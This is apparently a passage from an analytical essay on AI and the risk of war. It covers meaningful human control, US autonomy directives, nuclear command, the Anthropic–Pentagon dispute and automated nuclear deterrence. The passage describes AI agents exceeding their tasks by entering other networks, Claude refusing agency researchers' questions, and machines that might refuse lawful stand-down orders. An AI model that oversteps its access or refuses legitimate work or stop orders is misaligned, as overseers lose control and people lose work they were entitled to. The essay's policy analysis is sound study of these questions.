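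The blank check largely answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the official has volunteered to be held responsible. It might also make officials more careful about what they deploy. Schulzke's answer fits the patrol drone well, since ministers wrote its rule and officers chose where to send it. The network agent is a harder case, but the responsibility gap is narrower than it would have been in 2007. An official who gives an agent an open connection today can foresee that it might enter other people's systems, even if nobody can foresee which ones. The official is therefore responsible in much the same way as the owner of a dangerous dog.

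Finding someone to blame does not prevent a war, though, because the neighbour whose radar screens went blank has to decide what to do within minutes, long before investigators could identify who was responsible.

### Meaningful human control

In 2013 campaigners against autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over every attack. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

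A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target, the weapon should hold fire too. A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the results.

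Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A patrol drone that fires without approval could still be under meaningful human control if it could tell a warning from an attack and responded to each as its ministers would want. A president signed the unread plan, but it arguably fails the tracing condition because nobody responsible for it understood what it would do.

The definition is a better test of control than a signature, but it is hard to apply. Only morally relevant reasons count under it, so a weapon that serves an aggressor perfectly might still fail. People would then have to agree on whether a war was just before they could agree on whether its weapons were under control. The tracing condition is difficult to apply to language models because their developers don't fully understand how they work. If the condition requires full understanding, it rules out nearly every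 AI agent, and if it requires only a general idea, an officer could meet it after a short course.

Sparrow doubted that human approval would last. Air combat may become too fast for people to follow, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country removes the operator, its rivals have a strong incentive to do the same. He also noted that a pilot who keeps the final decision may still depend on an AI system to label each aircraft as friend or foe. Similarly, the officers who nearly intercepted the Chinese ship could approve or cancel the operation, but a chatbot had supplied the reason for it.

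### The rules in force in late 2026

#### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that those who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

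The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not apply to the network agent. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, because it increasingly decides what to strike.

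On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 text is still in force.

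In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes a shift from systems in which people initiate actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. But a distracted person who is only monitoring may not notice a mistake in time to prevent harm, whereas a machine that needs approval does nothing until the person responds.

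#### Nuclear weapons and the United Nations

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no means of checking compliance. Biden left office two months later. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that a section of the 2025 US defence act also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

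Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because countries have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other accountable. In 1979 and 1983, people decided how to respond to false alarms, and they would have satisfied a human-in-the-loop rule even if they had believed their screens.

The UN General Assembly has passed several resolutions on autonomous weapons. The December 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against, and led to consultations in New York. The United States opposed the next one, a year later. The United States and Russia both opposed another resolution, passed in 2025, on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. These resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty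 on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none was in force late that year.

Even allies use different standards. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American phrase about "judgment" with the British "meaningful human control" and NATO's demand for "clear human responsibility". A government could meet NATO's standard by naming an officer to take the blame for the patrol drone, without giving that officer any way to stop it.

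#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also limit what their systems do, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic for trying. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to exclude its products from military contracts.

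The courts have split on the designations. On 27 August a federal court in California struck one down, finding, among other things, that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and argued that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent.

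Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The dispute is partly about who may stop a military system. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can disable or modify, without prior approval, an AI system that US forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government has a good reason for this, since a supplier, or an enemy who hacked the supplier, could endanger troops by switching off a weapon during a battle. But the requirement also removes one of the few outside checks on how the government uses the system.

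### Giving up control to deter an enemy

All of these rules assume that more human control makes war less likely. Some strategists disagree, at least about threats. The players in RAND's wargame signalled resolve by giving their machines more freedom. A computer that launched nuclear weapons automatically would go much further, because the threat would no longer depend on a leader who might back down at the last moment. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Dead Hand, that looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own version, as War on the Rocks recounts.

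In *Out of the Loop Again*, the preprint of their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against Russian troops. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically.

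In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, participants who read about the computer put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 11%). A second experiment with the public toned down the description of the computer. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

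The third experiment involved 117 members of Parliament. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, but they put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

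The experiments tested a threat by an aggressor, so they are stronger evidence that automation could help an invader than that it would help a defender. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove this to an enemy who suspected a bluff.

A threat that works more often can still cause more wars. Suppose the enemy defies a human-controlled threat 20% of the time, and the leader launches in one out of ten of those cases, so the chance of nuclear war is 2%. Now suppose automation reduces defiance by nine points, to 11%, but the computer always launches when defied. The chance of nuclear war rises to 11%, before counting any false alarms. Automation would make war less likely here only if it reduced defiance below 2%. Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch extremely dangerous and do not recommend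 it.

### Matching safeguards to the routes to war

The same safeguard can be effective against one route to war and useless against another.

| Route to war | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| A leader wants war | Consent from people who don't depend on the leader | The leader's own approval, an obedient machine |
| A false report | Checks against independent evidence, and time for them | An off switch |
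| An agent exceeds its task | Limits on the networks and weapons it can reach | A signature on its original instructions |
| Two automated systems provoke each other | Limits on their responses, contact between the governments | One side's promise to monitor its own system |

Human approval does not stop a leader who wants war, because the leader is the person who approves. Nor does an obedient AI system, which makes the war easier to fight. The remedies are older than AI, such as a legislature that has to vote for war or officers who may refuse an illegal order. Anthropic's restrictions would not have been enough, because they covered autonomous weapons and surveillance but not the decision to attack another country. US forces used Claude in the war with Iran while Anthropic was still defending those restrictions.

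Catching false reports requires checking the evidence behind them. Switching off a chatbot doesn't help once an analyst has forwarded its false answer, because other people are already acting on it. Labeling every machine-written passage would help only if the label identified the original document for commanders to check. Whoever checks also needs access to that document and the authority to delay an operation.

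Limits on access are effective against an agent that exceeds its task, whether it is confused or knowingly breaking a rule, but they also reduce how much of its job it can do. An officer could instead approve every step, but would have only about 14 seconds for each request if the agent made 2,000 during an eight-hour shift. A better arrangement would let the agent work freely inside its own network and require approval only for the few acts that reach beyond it.

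Some safeguards also conflict with each other. A machine that refused unlawful orders could obstruct a leader who wanted an illegal war, as a conscientious officer might. But it could also refuse a lawful order to stop, if it misjudged the law or an enemy had deceived it. Designers could avoid part of this conflict by letting the machine refuse to attack but never refuse to stand down. An enemy could still disarm such a machine by forging an order to stand down, but couldn't use that order to make it fire.
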